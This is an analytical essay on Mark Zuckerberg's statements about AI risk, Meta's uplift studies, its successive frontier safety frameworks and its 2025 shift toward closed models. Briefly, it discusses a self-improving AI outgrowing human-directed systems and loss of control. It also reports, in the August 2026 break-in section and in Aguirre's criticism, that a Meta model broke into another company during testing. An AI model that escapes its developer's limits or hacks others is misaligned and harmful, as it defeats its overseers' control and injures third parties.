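Zuckerberg is less certain about biological risks than about computer security. In 2024, when Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons did not follow the same pattern as computer security, he admitted that he did not know whether everything would. In 2026 he called for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents. He said that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wrote that if harmful examples appeared, "we should adjust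 our strategy".

Since a company cannot correct weights it has already published, this plan works for open models only if the early examples are small.

A lack of computing power does not usually delay the defence against a disease. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. The first fully tested vaccines reached the public in December, after more than 1.5 million people had died. Testing and manufacture took up most of the time in between, and a better AI could have shortened them only in part.

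To address the threat of biological attacks, Zuckerberg wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control the physical production of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. Both measures would help whether or not models were open. But until governments act on them, anyone who publishes a capable model is relying on biological attacks remaining difficult for other reasons.

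### How one system could outgrow the rest

Zuckerberg's own essay contains the most damaging objection to a balance of power. He wrote that a self-improving AI could in theory learn to get 100 or more times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It might then be more powerful than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power.

The arithmetic is simple. If a system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much from it as others do, its share of the effective total is

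*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

With *k* = 100, a system that has 1 percent of the computing power has slightly more than half of the effective total.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and other companies to build a lot of computing power and devote the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. Suppose they reserve 80 percent for people and let AI systems use the other 20 percent to improve themselves. If those systems became 100 times as efficient and the rest did not, they would have about 96 percent of the total effective computing power. Reserving computing power for people therefore protects them only if the efficiency gains quickly reach the computers they direct.

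Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and he hoped that several laboratories would achieve self-improvement at about the same time. But a self-improving system could make its next advance before competitors had copied the last one. He also conceded that we may have no way to count on AI systems being benevolent if people do not direct them.

Zuckerberg's view had changed since 2024, when he told Patel that physical limits made a runaway scenario unlikely. In 2026 he wrote about how more efficient software might get around those limits. He would have had no reason to write this if he had simply dismissed the danger.

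### Critics and supporters

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, disputed the assumption that people would control their agents. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far smarter. If Aguirre is right, giving everyone an agent does not give everyone power. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI, which would limit Meta's rivals as well as Meta.

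Zuckerberg had promised AI agents that share a person's goals and values instead of Meta's. Roy Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, objected in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that some people value harassment or would ask for help in oppressing others. He also doubted that everyone would get an agent, since 22 percent of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access.

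Austin thought Meta's political spending was hard to reconcile with a balance of power, because the company was funding opposition to candidates who wanted elected officials to regulate AI. The newsletter Platformer reported that Meta had created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Zuckerberg may sincerely believe that such laws would do harm, but the spending would make sense for Meta even if he did not.

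Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open source. He told Chan and Ortutay that people need shared access to open AI when others can use AI to break into voting and benefits systems. But he did not want everyone to use Meta's systems, even open ones, because he thought only Meta would benefit.

People with no stake in Meta's plans have made similar arguments. Craig Kaplan, who designs AI systems, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would reduce it to below 1 percent. He also thinks AI systems could check one another faster than people can. Prakash Narayanan, who debated Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, thinks there is no such risk,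 because competition will keep any one AI from taking over. Both men rely on a balance of power but disagree about the danger, so Zuckerberg's use of the argument is not evidence of how large he thinks the danger is.

### "Normal guardrails"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him, but Zuckerberg did not. On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to act on safety by itself, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He argued that people would not want agents that disobeyed them, and that a company whose model did harm could face large claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, chief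 executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has urged AI companies to run as fast as they can.

These incentives are real for ordinary faults but weaker for a catastrophe. A customer may be satisfied with an agent that harms somebody else. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so a lawsuit threatens it with far less than the full possible harm. Liability is an even weaker incentive when weights are published, because it may be hard to prove which model a criminal used.

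Later that month, Zuckerberg said that AI will not kill us "if we do a good job and act responsibly" (IBTimes UK, *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Not Kill Us*, 2026). In an October interview with the Financial Times, he said he preferred to think of AI as a technology that engineers can build responsibly with "normal guardrails". He contrasted this with an "anthropomorphic vision" in which AI acts on its own, NDTV Profit reported. He would not give his P(doom), Silicon Valley's term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

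Zuckerberg's October remark can again be called a dismissal, but only of the fear that AI will act on its own. He still said that AI needed guardrails and that laboratories were responsible for safety, and his refusal to give a number does not mean he puts the risk at zero. The remark is difficult to reconcile with his August essay, which said that a self-improving AI would by definition advance its own goals. He may have been thinking of today's products in October and later systems in August. The interview appeared as Meta launched Muse Wonder, and a company selling agents to businesses has an obvious reason to describe them as manageable.

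### Wide access without published weights

Even if the balance-of-power argument is correct, it doesn't require Meta to publish any weights. Zuckerberg wants everyone to be able to use superintelligence, and people can do that without having the weights. Someone who wants a superintelligent lawyer can use an app that runs on Meta's computers, and a business can pay for an API. Zuckerberg planned to reach most people this way, with free versions for billions and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. On open source, he promised only that Meta would resume releasing "some" models.

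Published weights protect people from the power that a company has over users of its app. Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which Meta could not read people's information, but Meta could still raise the price or withdraw the service. People who fear concentrated power therefore have good reason to want open models as insurance.

Releasing the weights of the strongest models gives individuals only limited protection against depending on one company. Few own computers that can run Muse Spark Open, so most would rent access from a hosting company and depend on it instead of Meta, though they could choose among hosts.

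Zuckerberg's greatest fear is that one laboratory's system suddenly becomes 100 times as efficient. The argument for publishing weights would be strongest in that case, because publication would let every other laboratory catch up at once. It would also give the system to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and Zuckerberg did not propose publishing it. A leader who consistently applied the balance-of-power argument would have to weigh the danger of one laboratory's dominance against the danger of misuse, when the strongest model was most valuable to sell.

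### Belief and Meta's competitive position

*Zuckerberg's statements and Meta's position when he made them*

| Date | His view | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Doomsday warnings are irresponsible | Used AI in its own products and had no large language model to release |
| April 2024 | A runaway AI is unlikely, but some models may have to stay private | Behind OpenAI, with no API business |
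| July 2024 | Open models are safer | Close to the leaders with Llama 3.1, still with no API business |
| August 2026 | The main danger is that a few hold superintelligence | Widely seen as behind, but selling access to Muse Spark |
| October 2026 | Normal guardrails can make AI safe | Claimed to be at the frontier and sold Muse Wonder |

According to the newsletter Sources, the prevailing view in August 2026 was that Meta was still chasing Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV Profit reported that by October, Meta claimed Muse Wonder beat its rivals' best models on selected tests.

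Zuckerberg still worried about concentrated power after Meta's business changed. He expressed this worry to Patel in April 2024, and in September 2026 he told the Sources podcast that he was "much more worried" about a few laboratories or people controlling such a capable technology (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). That consistency is some evidence that he means it. But because the worry was present both times, it cannot explain why Meta opened its best model in 2024 and closed it in 2026.

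The behaviour Zuckerberg criticized changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he wrote that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a small number of companies, and he saw companies that sold closed models as part of the problem. In August 2026 he wrote that the most dangerous scenario was laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. This later criticism does not apply to a company that sells access to a closed model rather than keeping it for itself. The change suited Meta, which by then was selling access to a closed model. He still praised open source in the 2026 essay, but he no longer made safety depend on it.

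Zuckerberg has a long record of optimism about AI, which weakens the argument that he has no settled beliefs about it. His opposition to a slowdown in 2026 is close to what he said in his garden nine years earlier. A critic could still point to *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026) contrasts him with Altman and Amodei, who worried publicly about AI throughout the 2010s. Yank-Jacobs writes that Zuckerberg has justified his decisions in high-minded terms that changed with the political climate. That is a reason to distrust a new principle that happens to suit Meta.

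In August 2026, Zuckerberg warned against restricting what people can do with AI, and he did not cite danger as the reason Meta was releasing only some of its models. Growing fear could still have led Meta to close its models, since he took self-improving AI more seriously in 2026 than in 2024. The July 2025 letter also pointed toward safety as a reason. But if fear had been the reason, he would probably have said so, because a safety reason is easy for a chief executive to give and would have answered critics like Aguirre.

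The best evidence that concern about safety has led Meta to give anything up is Zuckerberg's statement that the company delayed Muse, its personal agent, by several months to work on safety and security. He said this while arguing that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay favorably. Even if his account is accurate, the delay concerned an agent that Meta planned to run on its own computers, where it could still correct mistakes after the launch.

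## Meta's safety tests and its rules for releasing weights

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta would not release a model if it felt that would be irresponsible. That condition could stop a release only if Meta looked for dangerous abilities and acted on what it found. Meta tested Llama 3 for such abilities, and since February 2025 it has had written rules about which test results should keep it from releasing a model.

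### The Llama 3 uplift studies

Two of the tests measured uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that accompanied Llama 3.1, describes both.

In the first study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with tools for searching the web and running calculations, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding.

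The teams with Llama did not do significantly better. This held for both the 70-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight models, and for chemical and biological attack plans separately. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

The paper does not give the number of teams or their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and none were highly skilled. The paper does not mention testing a version of Llama with its refusals removed, so the results may understate how much help a determined group could get.

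The second study tested whether the largest Llama 3 model made people better at hacking. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. The volunteers first attacked a simulated target using only the internet, then a different target of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Neither group improved significantly.

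Everyone used Llama on their second attempt, after some practice. The practice should have made Llama look more helpful than it was, so the lack of improvement is fairly reassuring, unless the second target was harder. But the groups were small. If 9 of the 31 novices had succeeded without Llama and 15 with it, a test that treated the two sets of attempts as separate groups would not have found the difference statistically significant. Comparing each person's two attempts would be more sensitive but could still miss a modest effect.

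Meta also let the models attack a vulnerable computer on their own, in 20 runs with the smaller model and 23 with the larger. The models were good at finding possible ways in, but never got in. A companion paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), still advised cloud companies to run Llama with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. A criminal running Llama on his own computer could leave Llama Guard out.

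These studies gave Meta a reasonable basis for thinking that Llama 3 added little danger in 2024. They are much less useful for judging its motives, because a company that cared only about its business would also have released a model with these results.

### The Frontier AI Framework

In February 2025, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out what it would do if safety tests gave worse results. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* points out that Meta had already promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such rules. Meta's framework is therefore weak evidence that its leaders had become more worried.

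The framework covered two areas, hacking and chemical and biological weapons. In each, Meta described attacks that could lead to a catastrophe, and rated models by how much they would help:

- **Critical:** the attack would not happen without this model, and safeguards cannot remove the risk. Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not make the attack possible. Meta would not release it unless safeguards brought the risk down to moderate.
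- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

High risk is hard to distinguish from critical risk in practice, because a model that greatly helps an attacker with every difficult step may well be the reason the attack succeeds.

Meta set no numerical threshold for significant uplift because, it said, the science of testing was not good enough to support one. Instead, experts would assess the evidence and senior decision-makers would approve the result. Meta's description of the science was fair, but this process left the most important judgement to people who also had business reasons to release the model.

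Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. In the Llama 3 studies, that group had only the internet. The framework defines an uplift study more loosely, as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. In an invented example, a team succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time with the internet, 20 percent with the best model already available and 24 percent with Meta's new model. The uplift is 14 percentage points over the internet but only 4 over existing models. If each release is compared only with existing models, small steps by several companies could add up to a large danger without any one release looking significant. That comparison is still the right way to measure how much a single release adds.

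The framework applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could release a model without applying it.

Meta used the same three risk levels for open and closed models, but its testing considered how it planned to release each model. Several of the safeguards it listed, such as filtering for misuse and blocking access from certain countries, work only while Meta runs the model. Meta could therefore reduce a dangerous model's risk to moderate more easily if it kept the model closed.

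Outside reviewers thought the rules were too weak. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that they covered only misuse by people, not what AI agents might do on their own. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the hacking thresholds very high and the proposed safeguards unpromising. One threshold required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network protected by the best security practices, though many real organizations are much easier to attack.

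### Whether testing delayed a Llama release

The clearest case of safety testing holding back a model's weights came in July 2023, before the framework. Meta's researchers wrote that they were delaying the version of Llama 2 with 34 billion weights because they had not had enough time to test it for harmful behaviour. Meta published a larger and more capable version that same day, and a month later it released a coding model built on Llama 2 that also had 34 billion weights. It never released the delayed model. Safety testing could therefore hold back one version of a model with little harm to the business, but the delay is not evidence that Meta feared a catastrophe.

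The 2025 framework is not publicly known to have blocked or delayed any Llama release. It had little opportunity to do so, because Llama 4 was the only new Llama generation Meta released under it. Meta released Llama 4 two months after adopting the framework. It wrote in the documentation that the model did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave no uplift study results like those it had published for Llama 3. Meta did withhold Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but press reports attributed that to the model's disappointing performance.

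If a safety rule never stops a release, it may be a formality, or the models may have been safe enough to pass. The second explanation is quite plausible for Llama.

### The 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a log of the main changes.

*Meta's release rules before and after the revision*

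| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| Main test for high or critical risk | Whether the model uniquely enables an attack | Whether it contributes substantially to one |
| High-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical-risk model | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
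| Who approves release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Safety report | No fixed requirement | One for each open or closed frontier release |

The new wording loosens the rules for high-risk models less than it appears to, because Meta could already release one under the old rules if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. The change at the critical level is more important, because the old rules required Meta to stop and the new ones let it continue if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

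In other ways Meta made the rules stricter. A model now needs only to be a material factor in an attack to count as high risk. Meta also lowered the hacking threshold to cover attacks on organizations with ordinary security. When it decides whether a catastrophe would be new, it now compares the danger with that in a world without general-purpose AI, which partly fixes the problem of the rising baseline.

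Meta also added some numbers. In one test, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If it solves fewer than 75 percent of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower. A model can reach 75 percent while failing most of its individual attempts. If each attempt has an independent 13 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

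1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75 percent.

A model that reaches this threshold gets a provisional rating of "high," and Meta must finish harder tests before deploying it. In one of these tests, the model tries to break into a simulated corporate network without setting off any alarms.

The number Meta gives for biological safeguards is less demanding. In Meta's example of an acceptable result, a model above moderate risk gives safe answers to at least 80 percent of a set of questions related to biological weapons, and to at least 40 percent when testers try to trick it. The model could therefore answer up to 60 percent of the questions unsafely when testers try to trick it and still meet the example. Meta says it may require more where the danger is greater.

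Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Under its revised rules, Meta therefore considers attackers who can retrain an open-weight model, as well as the attackers it considers for a closed model, who can only send requests. To find out how capable an open-weight model could become, Meta trains it further in the dangerous subject.

A model can therefore be safe enough to sell through an API but too dangerous to release as weights. If Meta applied its rules strictly, it could release the weights of almost no high-risk models, but it could still make money from closed versions.

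This makes a decision to withhold a model's weights hard to interpret. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the revision as a response to more capable models. Meta also reported that Muse Spark stayed within safe margins, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026). But those margins applied to a model with safeguards that Meta controlled, so they do not show whether Meta would have considered its weights safe to release.

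Meta probably made some of the changes to comply with the law. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Meta uses almost the same figure as one of its tests for a frontier model. Meta would have had to write much of this down even if its leaders thought the danger was negligible.

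### Approval by independent directors

Under the April rules, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was responsible for both building Meta's models and overseeing the decision to release them. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He therefore proposed giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them.

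The directors could make a difference if they insisted on seeing the results before a launch and refused to approve a weak standard. But Zuckerberg did not say whether they had to review a model before its launch, or whether they could block one that failed. They would also depend heavily on tests run by Meta's own staff.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". He can replace the directors, so they could restrain him only as long as he allowed it. If he overruled them on safety, however, it would be embarrassing to remove them over the dispute or to have one resign publicly.

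In the same essay, Zuckerberg argued that any policy delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. He accepted that taking more time might be worthwhile when the lead was longer. Directors who shared his view would need a strong reason to delay a release.

The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Meta planned to introduce the new powers. When Meta launched Muse Wonder two months later, it said it had followed its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the third name for its rules in less than two years. Meta did not mention the directors or explain how the new framework differed from the April version. It promised a full safety report "soon", so outsiders could not check the complete results at launch. Nothing in the launch announcement suggests that the directors used their new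 power, though they may have reviewed the model without Meta announcing it.

### The August 2026 break-in

News emerged days before Zuckerberg published his essay that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing. The break-in was one of the incidents that prompted Aguirre's criticism in Chan and Ortutay's report.

The break-in exposed a gap in Meta's rules. In April, Meta had added thresholds for models that deceive their testers or evade monitoring, but it had set none for models that escape their developer's limits. It had listed that as a danger that needed more research.

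Meta still published Muse Glimmer on 10 August after the disclosure, although it cannot shut down other people's copies. That may have been reasonable, because a small model that runs on a home computer is probably much less capable of such an attack.

Meta's own tests may matter more for open models than for closed ones. The Straits Times, citing two sources, reported that the Trump administration had told developers that month that it would exclude open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests.

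### Outside grades

The best-known outside grades for AI companies' safety practices come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. For the July 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very capable AI. Meta got a D, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. In December 2025, Meta got another D, while Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+.

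The index partly penalizes openness itself, because one of the July indicators was whether a company protects its safeguards against people who retrain the model. A developer that publishes weights can hardly provide that protection. The institute also campaigns for a pause in developing advanced AI, although outside experts assign the grades.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, looked more narrowly at how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Meta a score of 22 percent, below Anthropic's 35 and OpenAI's 33 but slightly above Google DeepMind's 20. By that measure, Meta's rules were poor, but not unusually poor among these four companies.

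Neither rating shows what a company's leaders believe. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, yet his company xAI also got a D for its safety practices in both 2025 editions of the index.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Low uplift is consistent with both explanations of Meta's releases, but internal records could help show which is right. The tests probably had little influence if Zuckerberg had firmly decided to release Llama 3.1 before the uplift results arrived, whereas the release did depend on them if he waited for the results and was prepared to cancel. The strongest evidence of caution would be a model that Meta withheld because of a bad test result, even though it expected to benefit from publishing it.

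The most useful evidence about why Meta kept Muse models closed would be two risk ratings for the same model, one with Meta in control and one with the weights public. Such a comparison is possible because the April rules call for an updated safety report when Meta opens a model it had kept closed. If Meta had rated the closed model as high risk for open release, caution could explain why it withheld the weights. If it had rated the model as moderate risk in both forms, its safety rules would have allowed it to publish the weights, so it would have had another reason for withholding them.

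## The change of course in 2025

Meta has published no such pair of ratings for the model it was planning in 2025, so this section relies on the order of events as evidence. In January 2025 Zuckerberg was still promoting open models. By December Meta was preparing a model that it might keep closed and sell. In between, a competitor used Llama, Meta's own new models disappointed, its spending rose sharply and new managers took over. Zuckerberg also began to say that safety might limit what Meta released.

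### DeepSeek's use of Llama

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written, and used them to train six smaller existing models, four from the Chinese company Alibaba and two of Meta's Llamas. DeepSeek reported that the larger Llama then solved 70 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o.

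DeepSeek, a competitor, had improved Meta's free Llama model and won attention for doing so. But it also gave away the improved versions and described its method, so Meta could learn from the work too.

According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), some Meta employees also objected that R1 itself used pieces of Llama's architecture, the arrangement of calculations in which a model uses its weights. Withholding the weights would not have prevented this, because Meta had described the architecture in research papers, and much of it came from earlier work at Google and elsewhere. To keep competitors from copying it, Meta would have had to stop publishing its methods as well.

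On an earnings call nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Zuckerberg said that recent news had only strengthened Meta's belief in open source, and that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. DeepSeek's success alone therefore did not turn him against openness. It became an argument for closing Meta's models later in the year, when Meta's own position was worse.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

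Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April. It advertised that an experimental version of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

Developers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download gave quite different answers from the one on LMArena. Meta had entered a special version, which it had adjusted to please voters. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model. The version Meta released to the public ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5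 Pro on LMArena, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of these models had been available for many months.

Meta had not broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, despite its title, that LMArena allowed customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Al-Dahle also denied a rumour that his group had trained the models on test questions. But LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had not worked on Llama 4 and had just left Meta, but his account fits the staff changes that followed.

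Behemoth, which Meta said had nearly two trillion weights, was supposed to be much stronger. In the launch statement that Willison reproduced, Al-Dahle wrote that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics tests, although Meta was still training it. Mezha reported that by May, Meta's engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to justify a release. Meta finished training it but kept postponing the launch.

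Llama 4's failure reduced what Meta gained from openness, since developers had less reason to build tools for a model they did not want to use. Meta also had little to gain from closing a weak model, because few customers would pay for it. More importantly, the failure led Zuckerberg to replace the people in charge.

### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Scale AI, the company Wang ran, prepares data that other companies use to train their models. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale. The stake carried no votes and valued Scale at $29 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Meta also got Wang and several of his best engineers, and CNBC described the payment as the cost of hiring them.

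At the end of June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Wang. It combined FAIR and the existing model and product teams with a small new group, later called TBD Lab, that would build Meta's next models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the programming site GitHub, took charge of AI products. Chris Cox, who had overseen the Llama 4 team, lost responsibility for AI. Zuckerberg personally recruited more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NetEase.

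Many of these recruits came from companies that sold access to closed models, so they would not have found it unusual for Meta to keep its next model closed. They also worked more privately than Meta's staff were used to. CNBC reported that members of TBD Lab, who sat near Zuckerberg's office, did not use the internal network where other employees shared their work.

### The July reports and "Personal Superintelligence"

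On 14 July the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The discussion took place the week before, according to *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), a summary published the same day. Zuckerberg had not approved the change. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* linked the talks to Behemoth's poor performance and to pressure on Meta to earn money beyond advertising.

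A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models and expected to train a mix of open and closed ones. The reply did not contradict the report, since Meta could close its best model and still publish others.

Sixteen days after the report, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not explain what these concerns were or which abilities would keep Meta from releasing a model's weights.

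Zuckerberg was more specific about business on Meta's earnings call that afternoon (Meta, 2025). Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said he did not think it had "particularly changed", because Meta had always released some models and kept others. He then said that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, and that sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors". He mentioned safety only after that, saying Meta would have to take it very seriously as it approached "real superintelligence".

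The commercial reason was the more immediate of the two, because Meta could soon have a very large model that helped competitors, but nobody had built a real superintelligence. The order in which Zuckerberg gave the reasons proves little, since Anmuth had asked about financial returns and Zuckerberg had already written about safety that morning.

Zuckerberg's claim that little had changed is partly fair. He had told Patel in 2024 that Meta would release a model if that helped Meta and was not irresponsible, and he could still have held that view in July 2025. But his estimate of the benefit had changed. In his 2024 letter he had argued that releasing any one model would not give away a large lead, whereas in July 2025 he worried about helping competitors. Model size alone cannot explain this change, because the largest Llama 3.1 model was already too big for ordinary computers when Meta released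 it, and hosting companies ran it for customers.

Some evidence suggests that his view of AI had changed too. He opened the letter by saying that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. On the call, he said the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress had so far been the most accurate. Expecting very powerful AI sooner would give him reason to worry about it sooner. But his example of self-improvement was an experiment in which Meta's teams adapted Llama 4 to build agents that improved Facebook's algorithm. Meta had already released Llama 4's weights to the public, so it evidently did not find this ability alarming.

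A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) saw the talk of superintelligence in the day's announcements as a way to draw attention away from an awkward change of strategy and the admission that building an open Llama had been a mistake. That may be too cynical, since Zuckerberg was backing his ambitions with a great deal of money.

### The cost of computing

Most of that money went to capital spending, which covers chips, servers and data centers. Observer reported in June 2026 that Meta had spent $72.2 billion in 2025 and expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

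*Meta's capital spending, in billions of dollars*

| Year | Capital spending | Total revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39.2 | 164.5 | 24% |
| 2025 | 72.2 | 201.0 | 36% |
| 2026 | 125–145 (planned) | – | – |

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. If Meta bought $100 billion of servers and expected them to last five years, its costs would rise by $20 billion in each of those years. To break even, the servers would have to bring in at least that much annually, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

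AI was already paying for itself in advertising. Zuckerberg said on the July 2025 call that a better recommendation model had led to roughly 5 percent more ad conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook. Susan Li, the finance chief, said these returns were strong and that Meta could measure them well. She did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026, yet she named it as the main reason capital spending would rise again in 2026. The top of Meta's internal estimate for generative AI revenue in 2025, $3 billion, was only about 4 percent of that year's capital spending.

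Meta still had no cloud business to rent out spare computers, and Li said in July 2025 that it was "not really thinking about" outside uses for its capacity. Semafor later questioned whether Meta's strategy made sense, since it was borrowing heavily to build data centers but lacked the kind of business customers that OpenAI and Anthropic had. Selling access to a model would bring Meta some business customers and let it earn money directly from its computers.

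In strict economic terms, the cost of the data centers should not affect whether Meta releases a particular model, because Meta has to pay it either way. Meta should compare only the revenue it would lose with the benefits it would gain. But spending on this scale changes what Meta can earn, because the data centers let it serve many paying customers. It also makes investors less patient. They objected in late 2025 to Zuckerberg's plans to keep spending heavily, according to Investor.bg's *Какво се случва с прехода на Meta от софтуер с отворен код*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg story.

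The pressure continued into 2026. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) covered the company's second-quarter results. Zuckerberg and Wang later described on a podcast how their laboratory began, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported the finance chief's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

### Plans for a closed model

By December 2025 the discussions of July had become a plan, though perhaps not a final one. CNBC reported on 9 December that Meta's next major model, code-named Avocado, might be proprietary. A day later Bloomberg reported that Meta might launch it as a closed model and sell access to it. *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg was shifting the company towards a model it could make money from, and that Wang favoured closed models. Later that month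 Wang told employees that Avocado would focus on coding, according to the Wall Street Journal. Businesses were already paying OpenAI and Anthropic for that kind of work.

Wagner and Griffin reported that TBD Lab was also using other companies' open models to train Avocado, distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Some Meta employees had resented DeepSeek for learning from Llama, but Meta was now doing the same with its rivals' models to build one that it might not share. This makes sense for a company that cares mainly about its competitive position. It also suggests that Meta could get some of the benefits of openness without releasing anything itself.

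### What the dates support

Of the possible causes, rising cost was the oldest, but it does not explain why the change came in the summer. In January 2025 Meta already expected to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and Zuckerberg still defended open source. Cost better explains how Meta's plans for a closed model changed. The July reports concerned a replacement for Behemoth. By December, after Meta had raised its spending forecast again and investors had complained, the company wanted a model it could sell.

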